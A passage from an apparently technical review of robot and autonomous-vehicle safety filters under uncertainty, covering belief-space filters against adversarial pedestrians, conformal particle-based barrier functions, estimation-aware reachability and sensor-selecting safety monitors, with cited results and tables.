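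A learned filter might benefit from having fewer possibilities to consider. If it has to guard against every hypothesis forever, it may classify every input as unsafe and have little basis for choosing among them. In a separate simulation at an intersection, the robust policy sometimes overreacted to another car and left the road. The robust policy was also slow. It timed out in 62% of the runs against the first type of adversary, which gave the person more time to cause a collision. Hu and colleagues did not measure these effects separately.

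The robust policy also failed more often against the adversary constrained by the inference hypothesis (22.3%) than against the unconstrained one (8.1%), although the second could do everything the first could. The failure rates therefore depend heavily on which tactics each adversary learned.

### What the filter gives up

The belief-space filter is permissive because it ignores hypotheses below the threshold, so it can fail when a person acts on one of them. When the adversary could break the inference hypothesis (second row of the table), the belief-space policy failed in 36.4% of runs and the robust one in 8.1%. Approximation errors are not the only cause of these failures. In the five-variable version, the belief-space policy ignored hypotheses below 20%. When the person acted on hypotheses with probabilities as low as 5%, it failed in 3.3% of runs, while the robust policy still never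 failed.

A person can exploit the car's inference by moving in a way that fits both types equally well. The belief update models each type's speed as a normal distribution centred on the middle of its range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s downwards for a Segway rider. If the two distributions have the same spread, moving down at 2 m/s is equally likely for both types and leaves the belief unchanged. The simulated adversary learned to keep the belief close to uniform by mixing the two kinds of movement.

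Staying ambiguous in this way does not violate the inference hypothesis. Both types remain above the threshold, so an exact filter still guards against both, and the only loss is time. A person can do more harm by getting the filter to drop the true type. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 m/s, the threshold is 20% and the belief starts at even odds. If a Segway rider stands still for one step, the probability of a Segway falls to 12%, and the filter stops considering speeds above 2 m/s. The rider then sets off at 8 m/s. That observation raises the probability of a Segway to 98%, but by then the car may already be in the way.

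A wrong initial belief can have the same effect. In one run, the car began with a 92% belief that the person would not cross and a 1% belief in each of the eight other destinations, each below the 5% threshold. The person crossed and later reversed direction abruptly, which violated the inference hypothesis. The belief-space policy got through safely because it could bring back hypotheses it had set aside. The contingency policy had ruled them out permanently and collided, while the robust policy stopped the car and ran out of time. This is only one run, however, and more than a third of the runs with an adversary free to violate the inference hypothesis ended worse.

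Hu and colleagues also combined their method with a neural network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. They found that an adversary could greatly change the predictions by deviating slightly from its expected path. Their policy, trained against such deviations, avoided a collision, whereas a planner that only updated its plan with each new prediction crashed.

### Certifying only where inference is trusted

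Since neither the learned filter nor the car's inference is perfect, Hu's 2026 paper estimates how often the combination fails. The basic test draws N random starting states from the set where V(z) ≥ δ, simulates a run from each and counts the number k that end in failure. It then finds a failure rate p large enough that seeing k or fewer failures would be very unlikely:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β

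With probability at least 1 − β over the random sample, the true failure rate is at most p. Of 20,000 ten-second runs, 438 failed. For β = 0.00001, this certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%.

Most of these failures happened when the filter's inference was wrong. In 475 runs, the person did something outside Û(z), and 338 of those runs failed. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 failed (about 0.5%). A designer could raise the certified rate by increasing δ, but this makes the filter stricter everywhere, including where its inference works well. Increasing δ from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the certified rate only to 98.7%.

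Hu instead trains a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict, from the starting positions and the initial belief, whether the person's actions will stay within Û(z) for the whole run. On new starts, it was wrong in 0.92% of cases and rejected 4.67%. The starting states that the classifier accepts and that have V(z) ≥ δ form the trusted inference region. When Hu repeated the test with 20,000 starts from this region, 107 runs failed, which certifies a safety rate of 99.21%.

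The gain comes partly from rejecting difficult starts. The certificate does not cover these starts, where the car has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. The comparison with a higher δ is still fair, because raising δ also works by rejecting starts, and the trusted region led to fewer rejections at the same certified safety rate. The classifier does not remove the underlying problem of wrong inference, which occurred in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. The other six occurred with correct inference, compared with 100 in the first test, so the classifier also seems to have excluded many starts that were dangerous for other reasons.

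### A fixed opponent and an unchanged distribution

The certificate applies only to the adversarial policy that Hu used in the simulations. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this adversary, which is reasonable but unproven. In the earlier results, the belief-space policy's failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 36.4% depending on the person's behavior, which is some reason for caution.

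Hu also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change the distribution of trajectories. The simulations already include the filter, so its effect on the simulated person is part of the result. Real people may respond differently, or change their behavior once they learn how such cars react. The assumption is especially problematic for a filter that may steer the car just to make someone move.

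In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call such a change an endogenous distribution shift. The car becomes more or less cautious, people respond, and the data used to set its safety margin no longer fit their behavior. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulate a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, but the car's predictions ignore this reaction. The car surrounds the predicted path with a safety zone meant to contain the pedestrian's actual path in 90% of runs. When the researchers set the zone's size only once, using pedestrians who did not react to the car, it had a radius of about 0.54 meters and contained almost none of the actual paths.

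Their own method starts with a very large zone and adjusts it after each batch of 1,000 runs. It takes the radius that would have contained 90% of the latest paths, with a small allowance for sampling error, and adds a margin for how much the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's behavior. The radius shrank to about 0.78 meters while the zone still contained at least 90% of the paths. Without the added margin, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early batches and recovered only once the plan stopped changing.

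Hu suggests both methods for extending the certificate to people who react to the car. Such an extension would need its own assumptions about people. To calculate their margin, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need a limit on how strongly a pedestrian can react to a change in the car's plan and a known safe radius for the first batch.

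## A robot that must approach danger to locate itself

The car at the crossing knew its own position but had to learn about another agent. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, by Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, deals with robots that do not know where they are. The robot has a map with a goal region and an unsafe region, but it could start anywhere in a large area. It has to measure its position before it can reach the goal safely, and the best places to measure it may be dangerous.

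In the simplest task, constrained light-dark, a robot moves along a line. It starts anywhere between −10 and 10, the goal lies between −1 and 1, and everything from 10 upwards is unsafe. Its position readings are most accurate at 10, the edge of the unsafe region. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) reports that in the original light-dark problem, which has no unsafe region, the best planners send the robot to the light, where readings are most accurate, and then to the goal. A planner that doesn't account for the value of information sends the robot straight towards the goal, where its position estimate is rarely precise enough for it to stop.

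In the antenna task, the robot moves in a plane and measures its distance to an antenna, with an error that depends on the robot's position. Each distance fits a circle of positions around the antenna. In the bumper task, the only sensor reports whether the robot has hit a wall, and it is wrong 1% of the time.

Robots had used walls and contacts as landmarks before. In *Belief Space Planning for Mobile Robots with Range Sensors using iLQG* (2021), a robot crossing an open space moves along a wall to work out its position. In *A preprocessing-based planning framework for utilizing contacts in high-precision insertion tasks* (2024), a robot arm uses touches and misses to rule out hypotheses about an object's position until only one is left.

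### Three controllers and a cloud of particles

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova divide the work of reaching the goal, staying safe and gathering information among three controllers. A planner can instead search a single tree of possible futures for actions that serve all three aims, but they argue that no time step suits all of them. Short steps let the robot react quickly, but the planner then can't look far enough ahead to see how useful a measurement would be.

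A reference controller treats the average of the robot's belief as its true position and steers the robot towards the goal. An information-gathering controller then makes the smallest change to this command that makes the belief likely to narrow. Finally, a safety filter makes the smallest further change that keeps enough of the belief out of the unsafe region.

The program represents the belief with thousands of particles, as POMCP does. Between measurements, it moves each particle according to the robot's command and adds a separate random disturbance to each. After a measurement, it draws a new set of particles, favoring those that fit the reading.

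The program turns particles into probabilities by conformal prediction, which relies on ranking. Suppose the true state and the N particles are independent draws from the same distribution. The true state is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1. If the program sorts the particles by their distance from the average and picks the one at rank

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

the true state is no farther from the average than this particle with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 particles and δ = 5%, the program picks the 95th. The argument works for a belief of any shape, including a ring around an antenna. The robot counts as localized once this distance is below a chosen radius, small enough for a ball of that size to fit inside the goal.

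Entropy, a more familiar measure of uncertainty, doesn't work here. After resampling, every particle has weight 1/N, so the usual entropy estimate is log N whether the particles are spread across the room or are all in one spot.

### A function that falls as the belief narrows

In control theory, a Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from where it should settle, and a controller that always lowers it will get the system there. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) had already used such functions on beliefs, to verify properties of a given model. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova use one to choose commands. Their belief control Lyapunov function W is positive until the robot is localized and at most zero afterwards. From every belief b that is not yet localized, there must be a command with

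E[W(b′)] ≤ c · W(b)

for a fixed c between zero and one. Here b′ is the belief after the next measurement, and the condition uses an average because nobody knows the reading in advance. If the controller meets this condition at every step, W approaches zero with probability one. A stricter version requires W to fall by at least η per measurement on average until it is close to zero. The expected number of measurements is then at most W(b₀)/η, rounded up, where b₀ is the starting belief.

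Nobody could write down such a function by hand for thousands of particles, so the researchers obtain it from reinforcement learning. A simulated robot loses at least one point per step until it is localized, and W is the total loss it still expects under the best policy, with later losses discounted by a factor γ per step. This total equals the loss in the current step plus γ times the expected total afterwards, so

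E[W(b′)] = (W(b) − loss in this step) / γ

The right-hand side is smaller than W(b) whenever W(b) is below the step's loss divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and a loss of at least one point, W falls on average whenever it is below 100.

The proof requires the exact best policy, but a neural network only approximates it. In a small example with two particles, the first condition held for 98% of 10,000 random beliefs and the stricter one for 95%. The robot had located itself by the end of every simulated run.

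Among the commands that lower W enough, the controller picks the one closest to the reference command, so the robot tends to take measurements on its way to the goal. The condition on W still requires the robot to gather information until it has located itself.

### Keeping most of the belief safe

A control barrier function is positive in safe states, and a filter built on it limits how fast it may fall, more tightly as it nears zero. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, applied the idea to beliefs that follow a normal distribution. In their example, a drone moves along a line towards a wall at position 2 and may be beyond it with probability at most 10%. If the belief has mean μ and standard deviation σ, this requires

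μ + 1.28σ ≤ 2

As σ grows, the drone has to stay farther from the same wall. In one flight test, the drone could measure only its velocity, so its position estimate became less certain over time. The filter gradually pushed the drone towards the middle of the permitted region.

A filter that assumes the worst sensor error everywhere is needlessly strict where the sensor works well. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead models sensor error as growing with the measured quantity. In the paper's simulations, the resulting filter was safer and less conservative than one with a fixed error model.

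These filters limit the risk at each moment, while the new filter limits it over the whole interval between two measurements. For each particle, the program records the smallest safety margin since the last measurement. It keeps the (N + 1)(1 − δ) particles, rounded up, with the largest recorded margins. It then looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition for every remaining particle. With 8,000 particles and δ = 1%, the filter keeps 7,921 and leaves out the 79 with the smallest recorded margins.

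As at the dark fork, the restriction arises because all particles receive the same command. If some particles are just left of an obstacle and others are just right of it, the robot may only be able to stand still.

In the light-dark task, the particles start out spread evenly over 20 units. Without any measurements, the filter would let the robot move at most about 0.2 units to the right, because by then 1% of the particles would have reached the unsafe region. Each measurement that narrows the belief lets the robot move a little farther, towards places where its measurements are more accurate.

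### A guarantee that weakens with every measurement

If the filter keeps the risk in each interval below δ, the probability of staying safe through M intervals is at least

(1 − δ)^M

With δ = 1% and five measurements a second, the guarantee over ten seconds is about 61%. Measuring twice as often would lower it to 37%, even though the robot would have more information.

To guarantee 99% safety over 50 measurements, the designer has to set δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%. (The paper's formula contains an error and would give 8.8%.) With 8,000 particles, the filter would have to protect every one, making it nearly as strict as a zero-risk shield.

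Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, avoid this decay by ranking whole runs instead of particles. They record the largest estimation error in each of many test runs and choose a radius that covers, say, 95% of these errors. The filter then keeps the estimated position at least that far from danger. The bound holds jointly for all measurements in a run, but it requires test runs in which the true state is known and later runs that resemble them. The radius is also the same at every measurement, so a good reading does not make the filter less restrictive.

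### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the particles are independent draws from the true belief, which holds only approximately after resampling. The proof also does not account for how the filter chooses its command, which is to keep these particular particles safe. The true state is not one of them, so it may be slightly less safe than a typical particle. The difference is probably small when thousands of particles constrain a command of one or two numbers.

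The filter must also always be able to find a command that satisfies all its conditions. Its barrier is the reciprocal of the safety margin, which grows without limit as a particle nears the unsafe region. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) proves that barriers of this reciprocal type keep a fully observed system with random disturbances safe with probability one, while a common alternative does not. The paper also discusses the role of unlimited control inputs in such guarantees. A real robot has limited thrust, so at some point there may be no command it can carry out that satisfies thousands of conditions at once.

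The guarantee for a whole run also assumes that no measurement turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. This is a strong assumption, because a measurement does not change the probability of danger on average, so if some readings lower it, others must raise it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being in danger, exactly the limit, and takes a reading that is right 90% of the time. The reading has a 10.8% chance of indicating danger, and if it does, the probability of danger rises to 8.3%.

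Vahs, Pek and Tumova calculated a similar effect for their drone. When the belief is exactly at the 1% limit, a single measurement has about a 9% chance of pushing it over. They reduce this chance by adding a margin to the filter. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova report that they never observed such a jump in their simulations and experiments. The earlier shields based on belief supports do not need to assume that such jumps won't happen, since they check every possible observation before they permit an action.

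In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate the margin a robot needs among an unknown number of moving objects. If the designer tolerates a 5% risk but runs the filter at 1%, a measurement can raise the expected number of objects in the danger zone by up to about 0.04 without the belief exceeding the tolerated risk. An object that suddenly comes into view can raise it by much more. The robot must also bring the risk back below 1% before the next measurement, but their controller does not enforce this.

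### What each controller contributes

The researchers switched the controllers on separately in 100 runs of each task. Each cell gives the percentages of runs in which the robot reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both, in that order.

| Controllers | Light-dark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51%, 100%, 51% | 53%, 37%, 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51%, 100%, 51% | 5%, 98%, 5% |
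| Reference and information gathering | 100%, 3%, 3% | 97%, 41%, 40% |
| All three | 99%, 100%, 99% | 95%, 98%, 95% |

In the antenna task, the filter made the robot much safer, but the robot rarely reached the goal. Its belief about its position was too wide for the filter to let it pass the unsafe region, and the reference controller did nothing to narrow that belief. Adding information gathering raised the success rate from 5% to 95% with no loss of safety.

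The filter alone made no difference in the light-dark task. The average of the starting belief is already inside the goal, so the reference controller is unlikely to steer the robot near the unsafe region. Information gathering does steer it there, because the most accurate readings are at the region's edge. Without the filter, the robot entered the unsafe region in 97% of information-gathering runs. With the filter, it could almost always localize itself from a safe distance, using less accurate readings.

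Therefore, in both tasks the agent can get good enough information from somewhere safe. Neither task tests the harder case in which gathering information is itself dangerous, like listening at a door when that can set off the trap.

The comparison also included two planners that search a single tree, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW. In the light-dark task, shortening CPFT-DPW's time step from 1 second to 0.1 raised the share of safe runs from 35% to 79% but lowered the share that reached the goal from 90% to 66%. CPOMCPOW showed the same trade-off, and neither planner succeeded in more than 56% of runs. In the antenna task, where both used the short step, neither ever reached the goal. These planners limit the expected cost of being near danger instead of the probability of entering it, so they solved a somewhat different problem.

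### When the filter and the search for information block each other

The information-gathering controller finds a command that lowers W, but the filter then changes it, and the changed command is not guaranteed to lower W.

In one run of the bumper task, the robot hit the right-hand wall, which split its belief into several clusters, some of them already inside the goal. The controllers proposed moving up and to the right, but the filter blocked this because it would have taken a large part of the belief through an unsafe region. Without moving, the robot could not hit another wall and learn more, so the controllers kept proposing the same command and the filter kept blocking it. The robot remained safe but stationary until time ran out.

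Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova use W to detect this situation. If the robot has gathered no information for more than a second, the controller stops trying to stay close to the reference command and proposes the direction in which W falls fastest. In this run, the new direction freed the robot and it reached the goal. The filter still checks the new command and could block it too. The researchers note that they have no formal guarantee that the test resolves every conflict, and they demonstrate it on a single example.

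Both conditions could go into one optimization problem, but they are kept separate because the filter has to run more often than the information-gathering controller and because small problems are quick to solve. Combining them would not resolve a conflict between them, because the combined problem has no solution if every command that lowers W is unsafe.

Robots can also get stuck when they know their position exactly. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that combining a goal-seeking function with a safety barrier can create resting points at the edge of the unsafe region, even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) mentions a remedy in which the controller learns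 to predict how long it will be stuck and adjusts the filter to shorten that time. The robot in the bumper task, by contrast, might have needed only one reliable position reading to get unstuck.

### How soon to look for a wall

The bumper task used a looser safety requirement than the other two tasks, in which the filter kept the risk in each interval to 1%. The starting belief in the bumper task was so wide that the robot could not have moved at all under that limit, so the limit was raised to 10%. For a ten-second run with 50 measurements, the formal guarantee of safety is therefore 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is practically worthless. In the experiments, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs.

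How often the robot stayed safe depended on how urgently it had to localize itself. When c is close to one or η is small, the robot can put off gathering information until it is nearer the goal. The switching controller in the table makes the robot gather information until it is localized, then head for the goal.

| Setting | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Average path in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
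| Switching controller | 95% | 97% | 7.54 m |
| c = 0.9 | 80% | 97% | 7.38 m |
| c = 0.99 | 89% | 87% | 4.43 m |
| c = 0.9999 | 74% | 91% | 3.65 m |
| η = 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.19 m |
| η = 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| η = 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

Delaying the search for walls shortened the path by more than half in some settings, but more runs became unsafe even though the filter was always on. A likely reason is that the filter ignores up to 10% of the belief in each interval. A robot that is still unsure of its position when it passes an unsafe region uses more of this allowance than one that has already found a wall or two.

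The slowest settings also left too little time. W starts at about 80, so with η = 0.1 the limit on the expected number of measurements is about 800, while a run has only 50. Yet these are the only settings in the table that the proofs could cover. For a W of 80, a discount of 0.99 and a loss of one point per step, the proofs hold only if c is above 0.997 and η is below 0.4. The faster settings worked better even though the proofs do not cover them, perhaps because the robot loses more than one point per step while its belief is wide.

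### Finding a repair station by touch

The researchers also tested the method on a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, which approximates weightlessness in two dimensions. The platform represents a robot that must reach a repair station inside a spacecraft after its cameras fail. The robot has a map, and its motion sensor detects when it hits a wall. The particle filter used 8,000 particles and updated fifty times a second, while the information-gathering command updated ten times a second. The function W was trained in simulation and needed no further training.

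In the first trial, the station lay behind a narrow corridor. The platform hit the top wall after 12 seconds, which narrowed its belief enough for the filter to let it through the corridor. A second bump after about 41 seconds determined its position in the other direction, which guaranteed that it could reach the station. In another layout, the platform started from two different places with the same initial belief. It needed one bump from one starting place but three from the other, where the first two left too much uncertainty.

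Besides touch, the platform used velocity estimates from an external motion-capture system, to which the researchers added artificial noise. It used only three of the walls because the air bearings tended to get stuck near other parts of the border. The paper describes these few successful runs but gives no success rate for the hardware.

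## Filters that predict estimation error, and monitors that choose their sensors

In the light-dark task, one system both estimated how uncertain the robot was and moved it to where it could gather more information. Two studies separate these jobs. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, build a filter that predicts how accurate a robot's position estimate will be, but in most of their tests the robot's actions cannot improve that estimate. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, build a monitor that chooses which sensors to read but cannot steer the robot.

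### Fixed safety margins

The simplest protection against a wrong position estimate is to stay farther from danger. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.4 meters, keeping the estimated position 0.4 meters clear of an obstacle keeps the true position outside it. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a Segway whose position estimate was off by 0.4 meters. With an ordinary barrier filter, the Segway left the safe region after three seconds. A filter with a stricter barrier condition, based on a bound on the error, kept it inside. Like a shield based on belief supports, the stricter filter keeps the system safe in every state consistent with the measurement.

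A margin set for one level of estimation error is wrong for others. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared two fixed settings on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor never collided under either setting when errors were small, but when they were three times as large, it collided in 15.5% of runs with the looser setting and 3.8% with the stricter one. In a simpler simulation, the stricter setting also slowed the robot down when its estimate was good.

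Other filters look for a single command that is safe at every possible position. Like the particle-based safety filter, they can leave the robot stalled in front of an obstacle. Rober and colleagues avoid this by treating the position estimate as correct when they calculate the effect of steering, while still allowing for the worst case in the rest of the robot's motion. They also trained a neural network to set the margin according to the current error bound, though the learned margin has no formal guarantee. A four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18% got past two obstacles in all ten trials with this filter, and in seven of ten with a standard one.

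### Predicting the estimate along with the state

A margin large enough for the current estimation error may be too small a second later. Paudel and Borquez therefore include the estimate and its uncertainty in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method computes the states from which the worst possible disturbances can force a collision no matter what the controller does.

Their main example is a chase in which an evader knows its pursuer's relative heading but has to estimate its relative position. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for this, updates both the estimate and the variance of its error. If the variance s is the same in every direction, it changes at the rate

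ds/dt = q − s²/r

where q describes how much random motion there is and r how noisy the sensor is. Both are 0.05 in this example, so s settles at 0.05. If the evader starts with an almost exact estimate, s = 0.001, the variance rises to about 0.038 within a second. A margin of three standard deviations grows from 0.09 to 0.59 in that time, although the vehicles collide only if they come within 0.25 of each other.

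The estimate also shifts whenever a measurement differs from what the Kalman filter predicted. Since nobody can know these differences in advance, the method assumes that an adversary picks them within the limit

|e| ≤ κ√(s + r)

in each direction, with κ = 3. A difference of e shifts the estimate at speed e·s/r. At s = 0.05 the adversary can shift it by up to 0.95 per second in each direction, which is faster than either vehicle moves. At s = 0.001 it can hardly shift it at all.

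The method counts a joint state as a failure if the estimated position is within κ√s of a collision. It then works backwards to find every combination of estimate and uncertainty from which the pursuer and the measurements together can force a failure within one second. With a fixed margin, a designer would instead compute the unsafe set as if the position were known, then enlarge it by that margin.

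At s = 0.001, the new unsafe set covers about 14 times the area of the one for a known position, and at s = 0.05 about 37 times. Even the almost exact estimate at s = 0.001 gives the evader little freedom, because the calculation allows for the estimate getting worse. Unlike at the pedestrian crossing, where the car was going to learn something useful, taking future observations into account makes this filter stricter because the evader is going to know less.

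Other researchers have carried uncertainty forward in time. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the predicted path of the estimate with an envelope that contains the true path, and keep the whole envelope safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses reachability to check whether an existing controller stays safe when its perception errors are bounded.

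### Fewer collisions and earlier interventions

Paudel and Borquez simulated 7,500 chases for each filter and each initial variance. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage in which the filter intervened. The belief barrier is the type of filter that Vahs and colleagues had tested on a drone.

| Filter | Initial variance 0.001 | Initial variance 0.025 | Initial variance 0.05 |
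|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4%, – | 28.0%, – | 25.4%, – |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 30.4%, 22.8% | 26.9%, 21.1% | 24.3%, 19.7% |
| Fixed margin of 0.67 | 10.7%, 76.8% | 8.5%, 55.9% | 7.1%, 46.7% |
| Fixed margin of 0.82 | 7.2%, 85.5% | 5.0%, 64.3% | 4.1%, 52.7% |
| Belief barrier | 7.7%, 76.1% | 5.2%, 60.6% | 3.8%, 51.4% |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5%, 100% | 0.3%, 98.8% | 0.1%, 91.3% |

Collisions become rarer from left to right even without a filter, probably because each run starts just outside the estimation-aware unsafe set, which expands with the initial variance, so the evader starts farther from the pursuer. The filters are therefore best compared within a column.

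The fixed margins fail because corrections to the estimate gradually use them up, even when the evader steers as well as it can. The estimation-aware filter allows for these corrections and intervenes earlier, on average 0.2 to 0.6 seconds into the run, compared with 0.6 to 1.7 seconds for the fixed-margin filters.

Most of these interventions were unnecessary in hindsight. With an initial variance of 0.05, the filter intervened in 91.3% of runs, but only 25.4% of all runs would have ended in a collision without it. So in at least 65.9% of runs, it changed the path of an evader that would have escaped anyway. Paudel and Borquez attribute this to the worst-case treatment of measurements and to sensor noise that they deliberately made large.

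The researchers prove that whenever the joint state is outside the unsafe set, the true position is free of collision with probability at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2), or 98.9% for κ = 3. The proof assumes that errors are normally distributed with the variance that the Kalman filter reports. The bound applies to each moment, not to a whole run, so a collision rate of 2.5% over five seconds does not contradict it. The researchers also used a neural network to approximate the unsafe set. At a variance of 0.001, where collisions were most frequent, a check against a more exact calculation showed that the network classified 8.5% of the unsafe set as safe.

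The chase does not show whether an even larger fixed margin would have done as well, but a second test, with a quadrotor flying past an obstacle in the wind, provides some evidence. Both the estimation-aware filter and the larger of two fixed margins prevented every collision in 2,000 runs with κ = 3. The estimation-aware filter changed the controller's commands about 19% less and let the quadrotor pass closer to the obstacle, with an average clearance of 0.49 meters, compared with 0.79 meters for the fixed margin.

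### A monitor that reads one sensor at a time

Udupa and Fu study a monitor that predicts whether a robot will violate a safety requirement within the next k steps. The robot carries a chemical through a building modeled as 45 connected places, where two obstacles wander at random. It must visit one laboratory before another and avoid collisions. Ten sensors each cover one to four places, but the monitor has bandwidth for only one sensor per step. A sensor misses what is there 15% of the time.

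The model is a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without control actions. The state moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s), and the monitor's query σ affects only the observation, which has probability E(o | s, σ). The state also records which laboratories the robot has visited, so that the monitor can recognize visits made in the wrong order.

Let W be 1 if a violation occurs within k steps and 0 otherwise. The monitor tries to minimize

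average over time of H(W | history) + α · expected cost of queries

H is the entropy of the prediction. It is one bit when a violation is as likely as not and zero when the outcome is certain. The weight α determines how much the monitor reduces its querying.

Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be right in front of the robot, where a collision is certain, or far away. If the sensor in front of the robot misses obstacles 15% of the time and never gives a false alarm, reading it reduces the expected entropy of W from one bit to about 0.32. If the monitor instead reads a distant sensor to locate a second, harmless obstacle, it gains information about the state but none about W, so the entropy of W stays at one bit.

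The monitor's forecast starts from its current belief b, written as a list of probabilities. The probability of k safe steps is

1ᵀ(DT)ᵏD b

The matrix T moves the probabilities forward one step, D sets the probabilities of all violating states to zero, and 1ᵀ adds up the rest.

A neural network picks each query from the history of queries and readings. Udupa and Fu prove that, for a given history, the forecast and its entropy do not depend on the policy that produced that history. Training therefore only has to change how often each history occurs:

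∇H = E[ H(W | history) · ∇ log P(history) ]

The program simulates runs and adjusts the network so that queries leading to uncertain forecasts become less likely. This follows the same principle as REINFORCE, with low entropy as the reward, and may find only a locally optimal policy.

### How much better the forecasts became

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The last column is for a monitor that knows the exact state at every step.

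| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained queries | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.126 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Training improved the score by 69% for forecasts one step ahead and by 31% for forecasts 15 steps ahead. The improvement shrinks because nobody can predict random movements far ahead, even from the exact state. At every forecast length, training closed between 69% and 75% of the gap to the score that the exact state would allow.

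Random querying is an easy baseline to beat, and the study does not compare its method with a simple rule such as reading the sensor closest to the robot's most likely position. The results therefore show that the choice of sensor matters, but they are weaker evidence of how good this particular method is.

The trained monitor also incurred a smaller penalty for using sensors, about 195 to 201 points per run compared with 224 to 230 for random querying. Keeping a sensor on adds 5 points per step, switching to another adds 10, and reading none adds nothing. When Udupa and Fu gave this penalty more weight (α = 0.06), the monitor incurred about 73% less of it than random querying did and still made better forecasts.

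### Why a query cannot set off the trap

Listening at the left door was dangerous because it could change the state to "caught". In Udupa and Fu's model, however, the transition probability P(s′ | s) does not depend on the query, so the robot and the obstacles move in the same way whichever sensor the monitor reads.

A zero-risk shield would therefore never need to block such a query. If it permits a move, it can also permit the same move combined with a query, because the reading can only rule out states. This does not hold if the query replaces a move, as scanning does in Evade.

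A query can still cost money, and when bandwidth is limited, reading one sensor means not reading the others. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, calculate when a measurement is worth making. In their example, an agent has an 80% chance of being in one state and a 20% chance of being in another, and each state has its own correct action, which earns one point. Without measuring, the agent earns 0.8 points on average. If a perfect measurement deducts c points, an agent that measures earns 1 − c, so measuring is worthwhile if c is at most 0.2. If measuring deducts nothing, the agent loses nothing by always measuring.

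In Krale and colleagues' method, the agent chooses each movement as if it will know the state exactly from the next step on, and only then decides whether to measure. The same assumption led an agent into the dark passage. It does less harm here because the agent can always take a perfect measurement, and they prove that the loss is at most the total cost of measuring at every step.

Some measurements do change the state, like the scans that used up a robot's battery. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a health app that has to ask its users how they feel. Frequent surveys tire people, who then respond less to the app's advice. Such measurements can lead to states that would not otherwise occur, so a shield has to check them like any other action.

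### Choosing what to learn

The evader in the chase cannot influence how much it learns, because nothing in the equation for ds/dt depends on how it steers. The same is true of the quadrotor. Neither system can therefore use dual control, which let the car at the crossing draw out information. In the terminology of *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024), these systems have no dual effect.

A sensor whose accuracy depends on location, as in the light-dark task, is enough to create a dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example with a sensor whose error variance is 1 + x² at position x. The agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its position has a variance of 2 before the next reading either way. The reading reduces that variance to 0.67 if the agent stayed and to 1.43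 if it moved.

Paudel and Borquez's third test has this property. A car measures its position from a beacon, and the error grows with distance. The car starts near the beacon and drives away from it, past an obstacle, to a goal, so its estimate becomes less accurate on the way. The estimation-aware filter accounts for how steering affects future accuracy. In 2,000 runs with each filter, the estimation-aware filter and the larger of two fixed margins prevented all collisions. The larger margin was active in 49% of time steps and the estimation-aware filter in 29%, because it could leave the car alone while the estimate was good.

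The smaller fixed margin, set for the typical uncertainty near the obstacle, led to only three collisions and changed the steering less than the estimation-aware filter did. A designer who knows where the danger is and how accurate the estimate will be there may therefore gain little from the more complicated calculation.

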